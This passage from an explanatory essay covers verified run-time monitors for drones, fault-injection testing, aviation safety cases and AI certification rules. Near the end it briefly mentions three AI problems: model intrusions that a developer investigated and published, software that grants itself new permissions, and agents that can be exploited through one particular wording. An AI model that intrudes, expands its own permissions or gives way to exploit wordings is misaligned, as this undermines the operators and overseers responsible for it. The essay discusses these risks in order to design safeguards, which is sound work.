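By induction, the program behaves as specified however long it runs. A correspondence that is preserved at every step in this way is called a bisimulation. For the thermostat, the tool splits the second and third items into 44 small statements and passes them to an automatic solver. Thirty of them are just checks that the program never reads or writes outside its buffer.

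While developing the tool, Scott and colleagues found eight bugs in Copilot, which have since been fixed. They included reads outside a buffer, incorrect C code and operators with the wrong meaning. In one case, the C code for the sign function returned 1 instead of 0 for an input of 0. Suppose a drone had to confirm before release that the sign of its climb rate was not positive. In a perfectly steady hover, where the climb rate is 0, the code would refuse a release that the specification allowed.

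The safety case should state the proof's limits. The proof covers the program as the Clang compiler translates it with optimisation switched off, so it relies on Clang and any later optimisation being correct. It also assumes that the functions the monitor calls when it raises an alarm do not overwrite the monitor's memory. For calculations with decimals, the tool by default shows only that both versions perform the same operations in the same order. It does not show that rounding errors are small.

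Scott and colleagues used the tool on monitors for drones at NASA's Langley Research Center. The monitors warned of dangerous mode changes, such as a switch to autopilot without a GPS signal, before they happened. The proof covered the generated code, while randomised tests and measurements provided the evidence for limits on time and memory.

*Monitoring Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) describes a similar approach for the stream language Lola, with a compiler to Rust and a separate verification tool. It contrasts this full proof of behaviour with an older Copilot check that ruled out only arithmetic errors.

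Running a second, independent monitor on the same data takes less work than a proof, but it checks only the rules that both monitors can express. In *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026), the main monitor found violations at six of the 32 time points in a set of recorded missions. A comparison limited to the rules without time limits flagged five of those six. Even full agreement would have been weak evidence with so few time points.

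### A correct monitor for the wrong condition

A faithful translation also preserves the specification's mistakes. The drone's stream program counts a height as unsafe if it is below 0 or above 3 m. In standard floating-point arithmetic, zero divided by zero gives a special value called "not a number", and any less-than or greater-than comparison with it is false. In C, the test would therefore count "not a number" as a safe height, and ten such readings would permit a release. A proof that the code matches the specification would still succeed, because both make the same comparison. Requiring the height to be at least 0 and at most 3 m fixes the mistake, because "not a number" fails both comparisons.

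HAKUTO-R is a more expensive example. Its software rejected the altimeter's readings as the designers had specified, so a proof that the code met its specification would not have saved the lander. Expert review may also miss mistakes in a specification. In the experiment by Siu and colleagues, participants trained in formal methods were overconfident about how well they understood the specifications.

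### Keeping the monitor from disturbing the aircraft

A monitor on the flight computer competes with the flight software for processor time and memory. The DLR team avoided this by putting the monitor on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits engineers can configure after manufacture. A tool translates the RTLola specification into a circuit and reports before the flight whether it fits the chip and how much power it needs. Baumeister and colleagues give these figures for superARTIS:

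| Specification | Memory | Look-up tables (logic blocks) | Power when idle | Peak power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geofence | 2,853 bits | 26,181 | 0.149 W | 1.87 W |
| GPS sensor checks | 4,792 bits | 34,630 | 0.156 W | 2.09 W |
| GPS against accelerometer | 3,441 bits | 23,261 | 0.150 W | 1.91 W |

None of the three specifications needs more than 600 bytes of memory. Logic is the scarcer resource, since each specification uses between 46% and 71% of the chip's look-up tables. The three would not fit together unless they shared circuits. According to the paper's text, the sensor checks need the fewest look-up tables, but by its own figures they need the most.

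The chip gets its data from the helicopter's logger, which already collects the position sensors' readings and had spare capacity, so the aircraft needed few changes. When the paper appeared, the team had validated the monitor only on replayed flights, with a test flight scheduled. In a replay the monitor cannot influence the helicopter, so the results don't show how well the aircraft would respond to an alarm.

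Where separate hardware is too heavy or expensive, an operating system can divide one computer into partitions, each with its own memory and guaranteed processor time. Goodloe's group runs Copilot monitors this way. The monitors sample the flight software's data at intervals. This leaves the software unchanged, but the monitors can miss a brief event between samples. Goodloe also points out that several monitors may respond to the same emergency at once and that their responses can conflict.

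Timing measurements have to come from the computer that will fly. *From High-Level Types to Low-Level Monitors* (2026) measures the memory use and delay of a generated monitor for drone messages, but only in simulation on a Mac mini. Such figures are useful for comparing designs, but they do not set an upper limit on the delay on a small flight controller that is busy with other work.

Complete separation is possible only for a monitor that just gives warnings. A monitor that controls a drone's release hook has to influence the drone, but engineers can show that it can only withhold a release, so that a crash of the monitor leaves the hook closed and the flight controls unaffected.

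### R2U2

R2U2, a monitoring system that began at NASA's Ames Research Center in 2013, is named after its design aims. The letters stand for "Realizable, Responsive, Unobtrusive Unit". Rozier and Schumann (2017), in *R2U2*, explain what each aim means in practice:

- "Realizable" means that engineers can express useful conditions and run them on different aircraft. They can load new formulas between missions without redesigning the circuit.
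- "Responsive" means that a verdict arrives within one time step of the data that settle it.
- "Unobtrusive" means that the monitor respects the limits of the aircraft it is on. On NASA's Swift drone, which had already been certified for flight, R2U2 could only read from the data bus.

For each condition about the future, R2U2 runs two versions of the check. One reports as soon as the answer is certain. The other reports "true", "false" or "maybe" at every time step, which also shows that the monitor is still running.

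R2U2 exists both as a circuit and as software, and engineers can run the two side by side to catch a fault in either. This works well against hardware failures, since a circuit and a program tend to fail differently. It is less useful against design errors, because both versions use the same algorithms and formulas.

The Swift drone was grounded for 48 hours while engineers looked for the cause of a data fault. A configuration mismatch was corrupting messages from its magnetometer, which measures the Earth's magnetic field. When the R2U2 team later replayed the recorded data through their monitor, it diagnosed the fault as it developed. One of the monitor's rules allowed at most one bad packet every 30 seconds.

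Rozier and Schumann acknowledge that nobody had extensively checked whether the code exactly matched the algorithms they had proved correct. Ferguson and colleagues cite a 2025 paper on a Rust version that is, according to the paper's title, a step towards a verified monitor.

### Connecting the monitor to the right data

Volocopter, a German maker of electric aircraft, worked with the RTLola researchers for three years. *Monitoring Unmanned Aircraft* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2024) describes four stages of testing for each monitor: recorded log files, a simulated aircraft, the real onboard computer with simulated or replayed data, and finally flight. Timing problems mostly did not show up until the second stage. One rule, for example, required a remote-control computer to switch to its backup controller within 200 milliseconds of losing the main one.

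The log files were tables of text, while the test flights sent data over a custom network protocol. If engineers had edited the specification to suit each format, the evidence from the log files would no longer have applied to the monitor that flew. The team's main finding is that the specification and the integration must be kept separate. They leave the generated monitor unchanged and put a replaceable layer in front of it to convert the data. When the monitor starts, this layer checks that the aircraft supplies every input named in the specification.

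That check catches a missing input but may not catch a wrong one. If the drone's monitor expects height above the ground and gets height above sea level under the same name, the mapping will still succeed. Engineers can catch this error with a test whose answer they already know, such as putting the drone on a stand exactly 2 m high and seeing what height the monitor reports.

The monitor's location also affects which data it receives and when. In Volocopter's flight test, the monitor ran at the ground station to inform the remote pilot, so it received only the data that the radio link delivered. Moving it on board would change the delays and the pattern of lost messages, so the engineers would have to repeat the integration tests. A monitor for package release should also log the height measurement it used for each verdict, so that engineers can confirm that the drone did not act on a newer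 or differently filtered height.

### Testing the check with injected faults

Fault injection means causing sensor errors on purpose to see whether the check catches them. Editing recorded data tests the formula and allows thousands of trials. Changing the signal on the sensor's cable also tests the software that reads, converts and timestamps the data, so both methods are worth using.

The size of the fault matters as much as its type. With a threshold of 1.68 m and the normal error model, the drone's comparison of laser and barometer should miss a fault at these rates:

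| Injected laser bias | Readings that should pass unnoticed |
|---|---|
| 1.0 m | 91% |
| 1.5 m | 64% |
| 2.0 m | 26% |
| 2.5 m | 5% |

If the measured rates differ much from these, either the error model or the code is wrong. A single overall detection rate does not show these differences, and a tester can raise it just by injecting larger faults.

The number of trials limits what a test can establish. If a check misses none of 300 independent faults, its missed-detection rate for that kind of fault is below 1% with 95% confidence. Ten faults injected into each of 30 similar flights do not count as 300 independent trials. To measure false alarms, engineers also need many hours of healthy flight and a separate measurement of the true height to show which alarms were false.

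When faults are rare, even an accurate check can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose the laser is faulty on one release attempt in 10,000, and the check catches 99% of faults but refuses 1% of healthy attempts. In a million attempts, it catches 99 faults, misses one and raises about 10,000 false alarms. Only about one alarm in 100 is real, and operators may well start to ignore the alarms.

Measured rates for monitors on real aircraft are hard to find. Goodloe's group injected faults into a system of redundant sensors and also flew it, but their paper gives no rates. The papers on the DLR helicopter, the Volocopter drone and R2U2 don't either.

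### Signs of a bad check in operation

Constant alarms usually mean that a threshold is too tight or that one fault is setting off many rules. When the DLR team replayed data from an aircraft they had pushed around a backyard, the monitor reported 113 GPS violations and 36 disagreements between the GPS and the accelerometer. Too few satellites caused many of the GPS violations. One of the DLR rules therefore warns only when the problem begins, not every second while it lasts.

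The absence of alarms is harder to interpret, because a crashed monitor raises none either. The drone's comparison should fail about 36 times an hour even with healthy sensors, so an hour without a failure suggests that the errors are smaller or longer-lasting than the engineers assumed, or that the comparison is not running. The DLR monitor could also have detected a failure without reporting it. It checked once a second whether GPS data were arriving, but it could report a violation only when the next message of any kind came in, so it would have reported nothing if every input had stopped at once.

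A correct alarm can also come too late. The DLR geofence monitor detected a crossing only once the helicopter was outside the fence. For Volocopter, the researchers extended the specification to estimate the time until a breach. On the delivery drone, a refusal that arrives 50 milliseconds after the hook has opened looks like a success in a list of detected faults. Engineers will notice that it was late only if the log records when the laser took the measurement, when the monitor produced its verdict and when the hook opened.

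## How aviation safety cases compare

Fault tests and flight logs show how often a check goes wrong, but someone still has to decide whether that is rare enough. The aviation industry has been making this kind of decision for decades. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes safety cases as traditional practice in aviation, which is a simplification for civil aircraft.

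To get approval for a passenger jet, a company mainly has to show that it has followed prescribed standards and that dangerous failures are rare enough. As Rushby explains, such standards specify which evidence to produce, whereas a safety case also states what the evidence is supposed to establish and why. Manufacturers may propose other ways of showing compliance, so they could use a safety case for an airliner.

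Explicit safety cases are more common elsewhere in aviation. *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases* (2017) mentions one used in air traffic services to argue that a shared block of airspace over northern Europe is acceptably safe to operate. Britain's armed forces require one for their aircraft. Britain's Civil Aviation Authority long asked drone operators for an "operating safety case" to fly outside the standard limits. In 2025 it moved to a structured risk assessment called SORA, which EU authorities also use.

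### Hazard classes and the one-in-a-billion target

US rules for large passenger aircraft classify each failure by its effects and limit how often it may occur. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the agency's guidance on these rules, gives the limits below. The last column shows the level of rigour that DO-178C, the industry's software standard, normally requires.

| Class | Typical effect | Limit per flight hour | Software level |
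|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | none | E |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 | D |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possible injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million | B |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion | A |

The last limit applies to each catastrophic failure condition separately, not to the whole aircraft. According to the FAA's guidance, it dates from the 1960s, when the British regulators who certified Concorde put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours. They attributed roughly 10% of these to the aircraft's systems, which gave a limit of one per 10 million flight hours for all such failures together. Adding up every hazard proved impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft has at most 100 catastrophic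 failure conditions and gave each an equal share of that limit.

No test could confirm that a failure occurs less than once in a billion hours. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 3 billion hours without a failure, or 1,000 years for a fleet of 1,000 aircraft each flying 3,000 hours a year. Engineers therefore calculate the rate from the failure rates of components, but the FAA doesn't accept the calculation alone. If experience indicates that the failure can happen, a calculated rate below one in a billion hours is not enough.

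By analogy, an unsafe release by the delivery drone would count as hazardous, because a falling package could kill one person but is unlikely to kill two. That suggests a limit of one unsafe release per 10 million flight hours. These rules were not written for drones, so a regulator might choose another figure.

The safety rules that apply to an aircraft function depend on the severity class assigned to its failures. Boeing classed a wrong MCAS command on the 737 MAX as less than catastrophic, partly because it expected pilots to react correctly within seconds. The strictest rules therefore did not apply to MCAS, which read one sensor at a time. After the crashes, Congress passed a law instructing the FAA to emphasise clear documentation of failure modes and of how quickly pilots respond to them, and the FAA's 2024 guidance follows that instruction.

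### Why software gets a level and not a failure rate

Failure-rate targets apply to hardware, which wears out and breaks more or less at random. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) explains that aviation's software guidelines deliberately avoid failure probabilities. The guidelines instead require more thorough work to find and correct mistakes when a failure would have worse consequences. DO-178C lists 71 objectives for level A and 26 for level D. At the higher levels, someone other than the author has to verify part of the work.

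Level A therefore means that people followed a demanding process, not that the software fails less than once in a billion hours. Rushby adds that this process aims to show that the software meets its requirements, whereas a safety case would extend the hazard analysis further into the software. HAKUTO-R shows why this difference matters, since its altimeter filter worked as its designers specified and still contributed to the crash.

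### Independence and failures that nobody notices

With narrow exceptions, the FAA does not accept a design in which a single failure can be catastrophic, however unlikely that failure is. A catastrophe must take at least two failures, and engineers may multiply their probabilities only if the failures are independent. The guidance describes three analyses that look for hidden connections. For the drone's laser and barometer, they might find these:

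- A zonal analysis looks at what is installed close together. Water that enters one panel might reach both sensors.
- A particular risk analysis looks at outside events, such as a lightning strike that damages both.
- A common mode analysis looks for shared mistakes in design, manufacture or maintenance, such as a software update that changes both height calculations.

In aviation terms, a crashed monitor is a latent failure, because nobody notices it until the drone needs the monitor. The FAA wants designers to eliminate significant latent failures where practical, preferably by detecting them automatically. Otherwise, one acceptable method is to limit how long the failure can stay hidden, so that its hourly rate multiplied by that time is at most 1 in 1,000. If the drone's monitor stops silently once in 20,000 hours, a self-test every 20 hours would meet this limit.

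The limit applies even when the combined probability is low. In one of the FAA's examples, an active failure has a probability of 2.5 in 10 million per flight, and a latent failure has a probability of 4 in 1,000. Their combined probability is one in a billion, but the design still fails the latency criterion. Without that criterion, a manufacturer could rely on one very reliable component while its backup was often out of order.

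Similar rules apply to warnings. If a failure would be catastrophic without a warning, the combination of that failure and a failed warning must be extremely improbable. The FAA also asks applicants to assess nuisance alerts, and wants warnings to come early enough for the crew to prevent an accident.

### A short safety argument for the drone

A safety case consists of claims, arguments and evidence. Lee and colleagues define a claim as a true-or-false statement about the system, evidence as material that establishes facts people can trust, and an argument as the rule that connects them. Goal structuring notation represents a safety case as a diagram, with claims (called goals) in rectangles, strategies for dividing a goal into smaller ones in parallelograms, and evidence (called solutions) in circles. Other symbols show context and assumptions, and a diamond marks a goal that still lacks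 support.

In text form, part of the drone's case might look like this:

```
Goal 1: At most 1 unsafe release per 10 million flight hours
  Context: approved gardens, wind below 8 m/s, no fog
  Strategy: cover each way in which a release can be unsafe
    Goal 2: The hook opens only after a "satisfied" verdict
      Solution: proof about the code, tests of the hook
    Goal 3: Ordinary sensor noise rarely causes a wrong verdict
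      Solution: error measurements from test flights
    Goal 4: A faulty laser rarely causes a wrong verdict
      Assumption: the laser and barometer fail independently
      Solution: fault-injection tests
    Goal 5: The beam reaches the ground and the hook opens in time
      (still lacks support)
```

Goal 4 needs numbers. Suppose the laser develops a bias of 1.5 m once in 10,000 flight hours. In a single comparison, the barometer misses such a bias 64% of the time, so the rate of missed faults is

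$$10^{-4} \times 0.64 = 6.4 \times 10^{-5} \text{ per flight hour}.$$

If every missed fault counts as an unsafe release, the rate is 640 times the limit in goal 1. This count is cautious, because a laser that reads too high makes the drone fly too low, which is usually less dangerous. If only half the faults are dangerous, the rate is still 320 times the limit.

For a fault rate of 1 in 10,000 per hour, the check could miss at most this share of faults:

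| Limit per flight hour | Largest acceptable share of missed faults |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 10% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.1% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.001% |

A stricter threshold cannot get the barometer from 64% to 0.1%, because the threshold would have to shrink from 1.68 m to about 5 cm, and 92% of comparisons between healthy sensors would then fail.

Repeating the comparison does little to reduce the chance of missing the fault if the sensor errors persist. A constant bias is the same in every reading, and the barometer's error can last for many seconds. If neither changes, all 16 comparisons give the same answer and the chance stays at 64%. Noise in the laser helps a little, which is why the chance was about 52% for ten comparisons with a constant barometer error. If each comparison had an independent 64% chance of missing the fault, 16 in a row would bring the chance below 0.1%.

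An independent sensor could do much better. A radar altimeter as precise as the laser would almost never miss a 1.5 m difference because of noise. To meet the limit, it would have to catch all but 1 in 640 of the faults that the barometer misses. But if 1% of laser faults have a cause that affects the radar in the same way, such as a shared power supply, about 6.4 faults per 10 million hours still get through, and Goal 1 fails by a factor of six however good the radar is otherwise.

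The calculation also counts each fault only once, although a biased laser stays biased on the next flight. If the barometer's error varies between flights but stays constant during each one, the comparison will miss a faulty laser on about 1.8 flights on average before catching it. Checking the laser against a known height on the launch pad before every flight would prevent most of these repeats, but it would not catch a fault that begins in the air.

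Finally, the rate of 1 in 10,000 also needs evidence. About 30,000 flight hours without such a fault would support it with 95% confidence, and a large fleet can collect that many. But those hours are weak evidence about a new software version. Unlike a random hardware fault, a software fault can affect many drones at once. At Pendleton, two drones with the same update crashed within four minutes.

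### Side by side with a run-time check

| | Certification of an airliner | Safety case | Run-time check |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the claim? | Each foreseen failure is rare enough for its effects | The system is acceptably safe for a stated use | A condition holds now |
| When do people or programs test it? | Before approval and after design changes | Before approval and at later reviews | Before each action |
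| Who judges? | The manufacturer and the regulator | The operator, reviewers and often a regulator | The monitor |
| What happens when an assumption breaks? | Investigators find the cause, and the regulator may order changes or ground the fleet | The owner revises the case and may suspend operation | The system refuses or switches to a fallback, if the monitor detects the problem |

A run-time check reacts within a fraction of a second, but it can't detect that its own condition is wrong. For example, the drone's monitor can't detect that a 3 m limit is too high for a glass bottle. People can find such errors, though this may take months and sometimes happens only after an accident. The safety case should therefore include the check as one piece of evidence, together with its measured error rates.

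### Monitoring the assumptions of a safety case

Rushby proposes a closer connection, in which monitors check the safety case's assumptions while the system operates. The proposal concerns adaptive flight controls, which change their behaviour in flight, so nobody can fully specify it in advance. An aircraft might use them only when damage or an extreme attitude has made its normal controls ineffective. Switching to them is then the dangerous step, because an unnecessary switch replaces working controls with unpredictable ones.

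A sound safety case lists the assumptions that the normal controls rely on. If the aircraft switches away from those controls only when one of these assumptions has failed, there is a strong argument that it switches only in exceptional circumstances. The strength of that argument depends on how complete and precise the list is.

Later researchers let the safety case itself change. *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases* combines existing evidence with new evidence about each change the software makes to its own configuration. *ACCESS* (2024) evaluates a safety case using data from the running system, with an autonomous underwater vehicle as its example. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) calculates during a mission how confident one can be that a chosen safety property holds, and shows the result to the people supervising. It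 leaves open how these numbers should change the written argument between missions.

For the drone, the more useful changes would probably happen between flights. For example, if fleet data showed that the barometer's errors last longer than assumed, the engineers would have to withdraw any evidence that relied on its readings being independent, even if no drone had made an unsafe release. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) connects such updates to safety performance indicators, which aviation has long used to track operations.

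*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) warns that fixed arguments can become obsolete as conditions change, but it also finds that most run-time methods connect poorly to the proofs from the design stage. It proposes a framework to join them. Some assumptions are also hard to monitor. For example, flight data cannot show that two sensors fail independently until enough failures have occurred. It also matters who approves a revised case, because software that grants itself a new permission is much more worrying than software that withdraws one when evidence weakens.

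### Multiplying by the chance that a monitor is imperfect

Rushby also summarises a reliability argument developed with Bev Littlewood. It concerns a complicated program paired with a monitor so simple that engineers may have proved it completely correct. Suppose the drone's release program makes a dangerous request once in 1,000 attempts, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the monitor contains any mistake that could ever make it fail. Then

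$$\Pr(\text{both fail}) \le \frac{1}{1{,}000} \times \frac{1}{1{,}000} = \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000}.$$

Engineers normally can't multiply the failure rates of two programs like this, because both may fail on the same difficult inputs. The argument avoids this problem by using the probability that the monitor is flawed instead of its failure rate. Whether the monitor contains a mistake does not change from one attempt to the next. In the worst case, a flawed monitor fails every time the release program does. Both then fail together only if the program fails and the monitor is flawed, which gives the product above.

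The product is valid when the two probabilities are known. In practice, an assessor estimates both, and the same misunderstanding could make both estimates too low. The chance of imperfection is particularly hard to estimate because Rushby interprets it as the share of similarly engineered systems that would ever fail, and nobody has a thousand comparable monitors to count. Scott and colleagues found eight bugs in Copilot, which suggests caution about claiming a 1 in 1,000 chance of imperfection for generated code without a proof.

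A monitor that triggers a fallback can also do harm by triggering it needlessly. This can happen even when the main program works, so the first factor, 1 in 1,000, drops out of the multiplication. Rushby therefore finds that the result in such designs depends mainly on whether the monitor is perfect. For the drone's hook, a needless refusal is usually harmless, so the multiplication is more useful than it would have been for the spoilers at Warsaw.

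The argument doesn't reduce the 64% in goal 4 either, because even a perfect monitor program can receive a biased height. Engineers have to add the risk from wrong sensor data separately.

### Criticisms of safety cases

Rushby acknowledges that large, complex arguments can look plausible but be flawed. The best-known example is the safety case for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod patrol aircraft. On 2 September 2006, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, found that the safety case should have identified the danger. The people who prepared it had largely assumed that an aircraft with decades of service was safe anyway, so the work became a paperwork exercise.

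Nancy Leveson, who developed the STPA method of hazard analysis, argues that this is a general risk, because people who have to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't (confirmation bias). She recommends asking engineers to look for ways the system could be unsafe. A drone team could make this mistake without being dishonest. If it tests the height comparison only with laser biases of 2.5 m, it will report that the check catches 95% of faults and never discover that the check misses 64% of 1.5 m biases.

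Defenders of safety cases can reply that Haddon-Cave wanted to improve them, not abolish them. He recommended shorter ones, written by people who know the aircraft, and proposed the name "risk case" to direct attention to what could go wrong. Rushby proposes letting a program check the logic so that experts can spend their time on whether the assumptions are believable. That helps against gaps in the reasoning, but a program cannot detect that a team chose tests that make its system look safer than it is. An outside reviewer with authority to choose which faults to test would be a better safeguard against that.

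Engineers also choose the hazard classes and assumptions in ordinary certification, as the 737 MAX shows, so prescribed standards do not remove the bias. A safety case at least records those choices where a critic can find them. Standards, however, set a minimum quality that even a mediocre team has to reach.

### Current rules for machine learning

Europe's regulator, EASA, has moved furthest towards specific rules. In a 2026 paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, it distinguishes four levels of AI. Level 0 only gathers and analyses information, level 1 assists people, level 2 acts under human oversight, and level 3 acts with little or no human intervention in real time. An unsupervised delivery drone would be level 3.

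On 10 November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, which proposes standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics. It covers systems that assist people or work with them, so it does not cover level 3. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that the public comment period had closed in March and that EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will apply the general standards to particular areas of aviation.

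EASA's concept paper of 3 June 2026 explores level 3, including operations in which the human is remote or absent. The paper is draft guidance, and EASA accepted comments on it until 12 August. Builders of autonomous drones can use it to see what evidence EASA is likely to want, but it contains no settled rule for them to comply with. EASA suggests that authorities ask, among other things, how the operator will detect falling performance, changes in the data and unexpected behaviour after deployment. A run-time monitor can help with this detection.

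The FAA has no comparable set of rules for machine learning. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) favours gradual introduction and distinguishes systems that finish learning before they enter service from those that continue to learn. The agency can write special conditions for novel functions on one aircraft type. *FAA Proposes Criteria for Embraer E195-E2 Automated Takeoff System* (Daleo, 2026) reports that the agency proposed such conditions in October for what Embraer bills as the first automated take-off system on a commercial passenger jet. The proposed conditions deal with the runway distance needed when the speed at which the aircraft lifts its nose varies.

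Approvals of this kind can later become general standards. In June 2026, the FAA proposed adding frequently used ones to its rules for large aircraft (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Proposes Part 25 Certification Updates*). The same month, the FAA and EASA agreed to hold regular leadership reviews of certification and flight-deck automation (Ryan, 2026, *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals*).

ASTM International's standard F3269, first published in 2017, covers run-time assurance. It gives builders and regulators a shared design to discuss, but following it is not enough to get approval.

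Learned components raise the problem of failure rates again. Pai expects regulators to require both an assurance level and a failure target for them, and shows how to derive the target for a network that recognises "No Entry" signs while an aircraft taxis. A missed sign counts as minor because the pilot is also watching. After dividing the permitted risk among the parts of the system, Pai sets the network's target at 2 failures in 10,000.

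The network sees each sign in 12 images. Suppose, for illustration, that the system needs six detections to raise an alert. If errors were independent from image to image, the network could miss the sign in about 12% of images and still meet the target. But Pai points out that a trained network always gives the same answer to the same input, so it may well miss an unusual sign in all 12 images, which are very similar. In the extreme case, where the network misses a sign in either all 12 images or none, it could miss no more than 0.02% of signs and still meet the target.

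### A neural network with a table of its mistakes

For some tasks, engineers can find every mistake in advance. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani et al., 2026) studies collision avoidance, where a table gives the right advice for each combination of positions and speeds. The full table for the planned system does not fit on an aircraft. Even a horizontal version reduced by a factor of about 180 takes more than 2 gigabytes, and a recent flight management computer has half a gigabyte of memory.

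A neural network can learn most of the table and takes much less space, but it gets some entries wrong. Christensen and colleagues therefore run the network on every entry and store the ones it gets wrong, with the right answers, in a small second table. In flight, the system checks the small table first and uses the network only if the entry isn't there. In the best designs, the network gets at least 97% of the entries right. Together, the network and the small table take almost 1,000 times less space than the original table for the simplified horizontal system, and more than 10 times less for the vertical one.

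The combined system is guaranteed to agree with the original at every point in the table, but not at values between the points, where a real aircraft will usually be. An earlier version of the method used formal tools to check whole regions between points, but only for fixed speeds and a single value of the time to closest approach. The full official tables are up to 10,000 times larger than those in this study.

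If a sensor reports the wrong position for the other aircraft, even a perfect copy of the table will return advice that is right only for that reported position. The method also needs a complete list of right answers. Engineers calculated one for collision avoidance, but nobody has one for whether an image contains a person, so a safety net of this kind could not replace the drone's camera monitor.

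### What other autonomous agents can borrow

Several aviation practices transfer easily. A team that builds a warehouse robot or a refund agent can rank failures by harm, demand more evidence for the worst ones, and reject designs in which one wrong observation leads to disaster. It can test its monitors regularly for silent failure. It can also write down each assumption with its evidence and what happens if the assumption is false.

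The numbers transfer less well because they rely on stable designs. An airliner keeps its approved design until someone approves a change. Lee and colleagues note that the owner of an AI application often depends on another company's model, which that company may update without notice. The evidence then applies only to the old version. Owners can stay on one model version if the supplier allows it. Otherwise, they can repeat their tests after each change and withdraw risky permissions until they have the results.

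Failure rates are harder to estimate for language-model agents than for aircraft parts. Engineers know how often a pressure sensor breaks because thousands of identical ones have flown for years. A language-model agent can fail because of one particular wording, and a customer who discovers that wording can use it repeatedly, which an average over past conversations doesn't predict. Lee and colleagues add that AI developers often discover what a model can do only after training it, and that many tasks have no agreed right answer to test against. Developers then argue that the system is no worse than the existing one, which is a weaker claim than that it is safe. For such agents, a hard limit on what a wrong action can do, such as a maximum refund, is often easier to defend than an estimated error rate.

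Aviation gets much of its data from incident reporting. Recorders preserve what happened, independent investigators publish the causes, and other manufacturers can learn from them. Most other autonomous systems have no reporting this thorough. Anthropic investigated its own models' intrusions and chose to publish the results, which is useful, but the company controlled both the investigation and the decision to publish. Coverage is incomplete even for drones. The NTSB investigated the crashes at Pendleton but declined to investigate a later Amazon drone incident in Texas.

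An independent regulator can refuse approval even when a company is convinced by its own argument. That independence can be weak in aviation too. The FAA both runs US air traffic control and oversees its safety. *Democratic lawmakers take aim at FAA's new AI-driven air traffic tool* (Johnsson, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Democratic lawmakers wanted Congress's audit office to review how the agency had assessed the tool's risks. Companies that deploy agents without a regulator can hire outside assessors, but an assessor whom the company pays and can dismiss has much less power to stop a launch.
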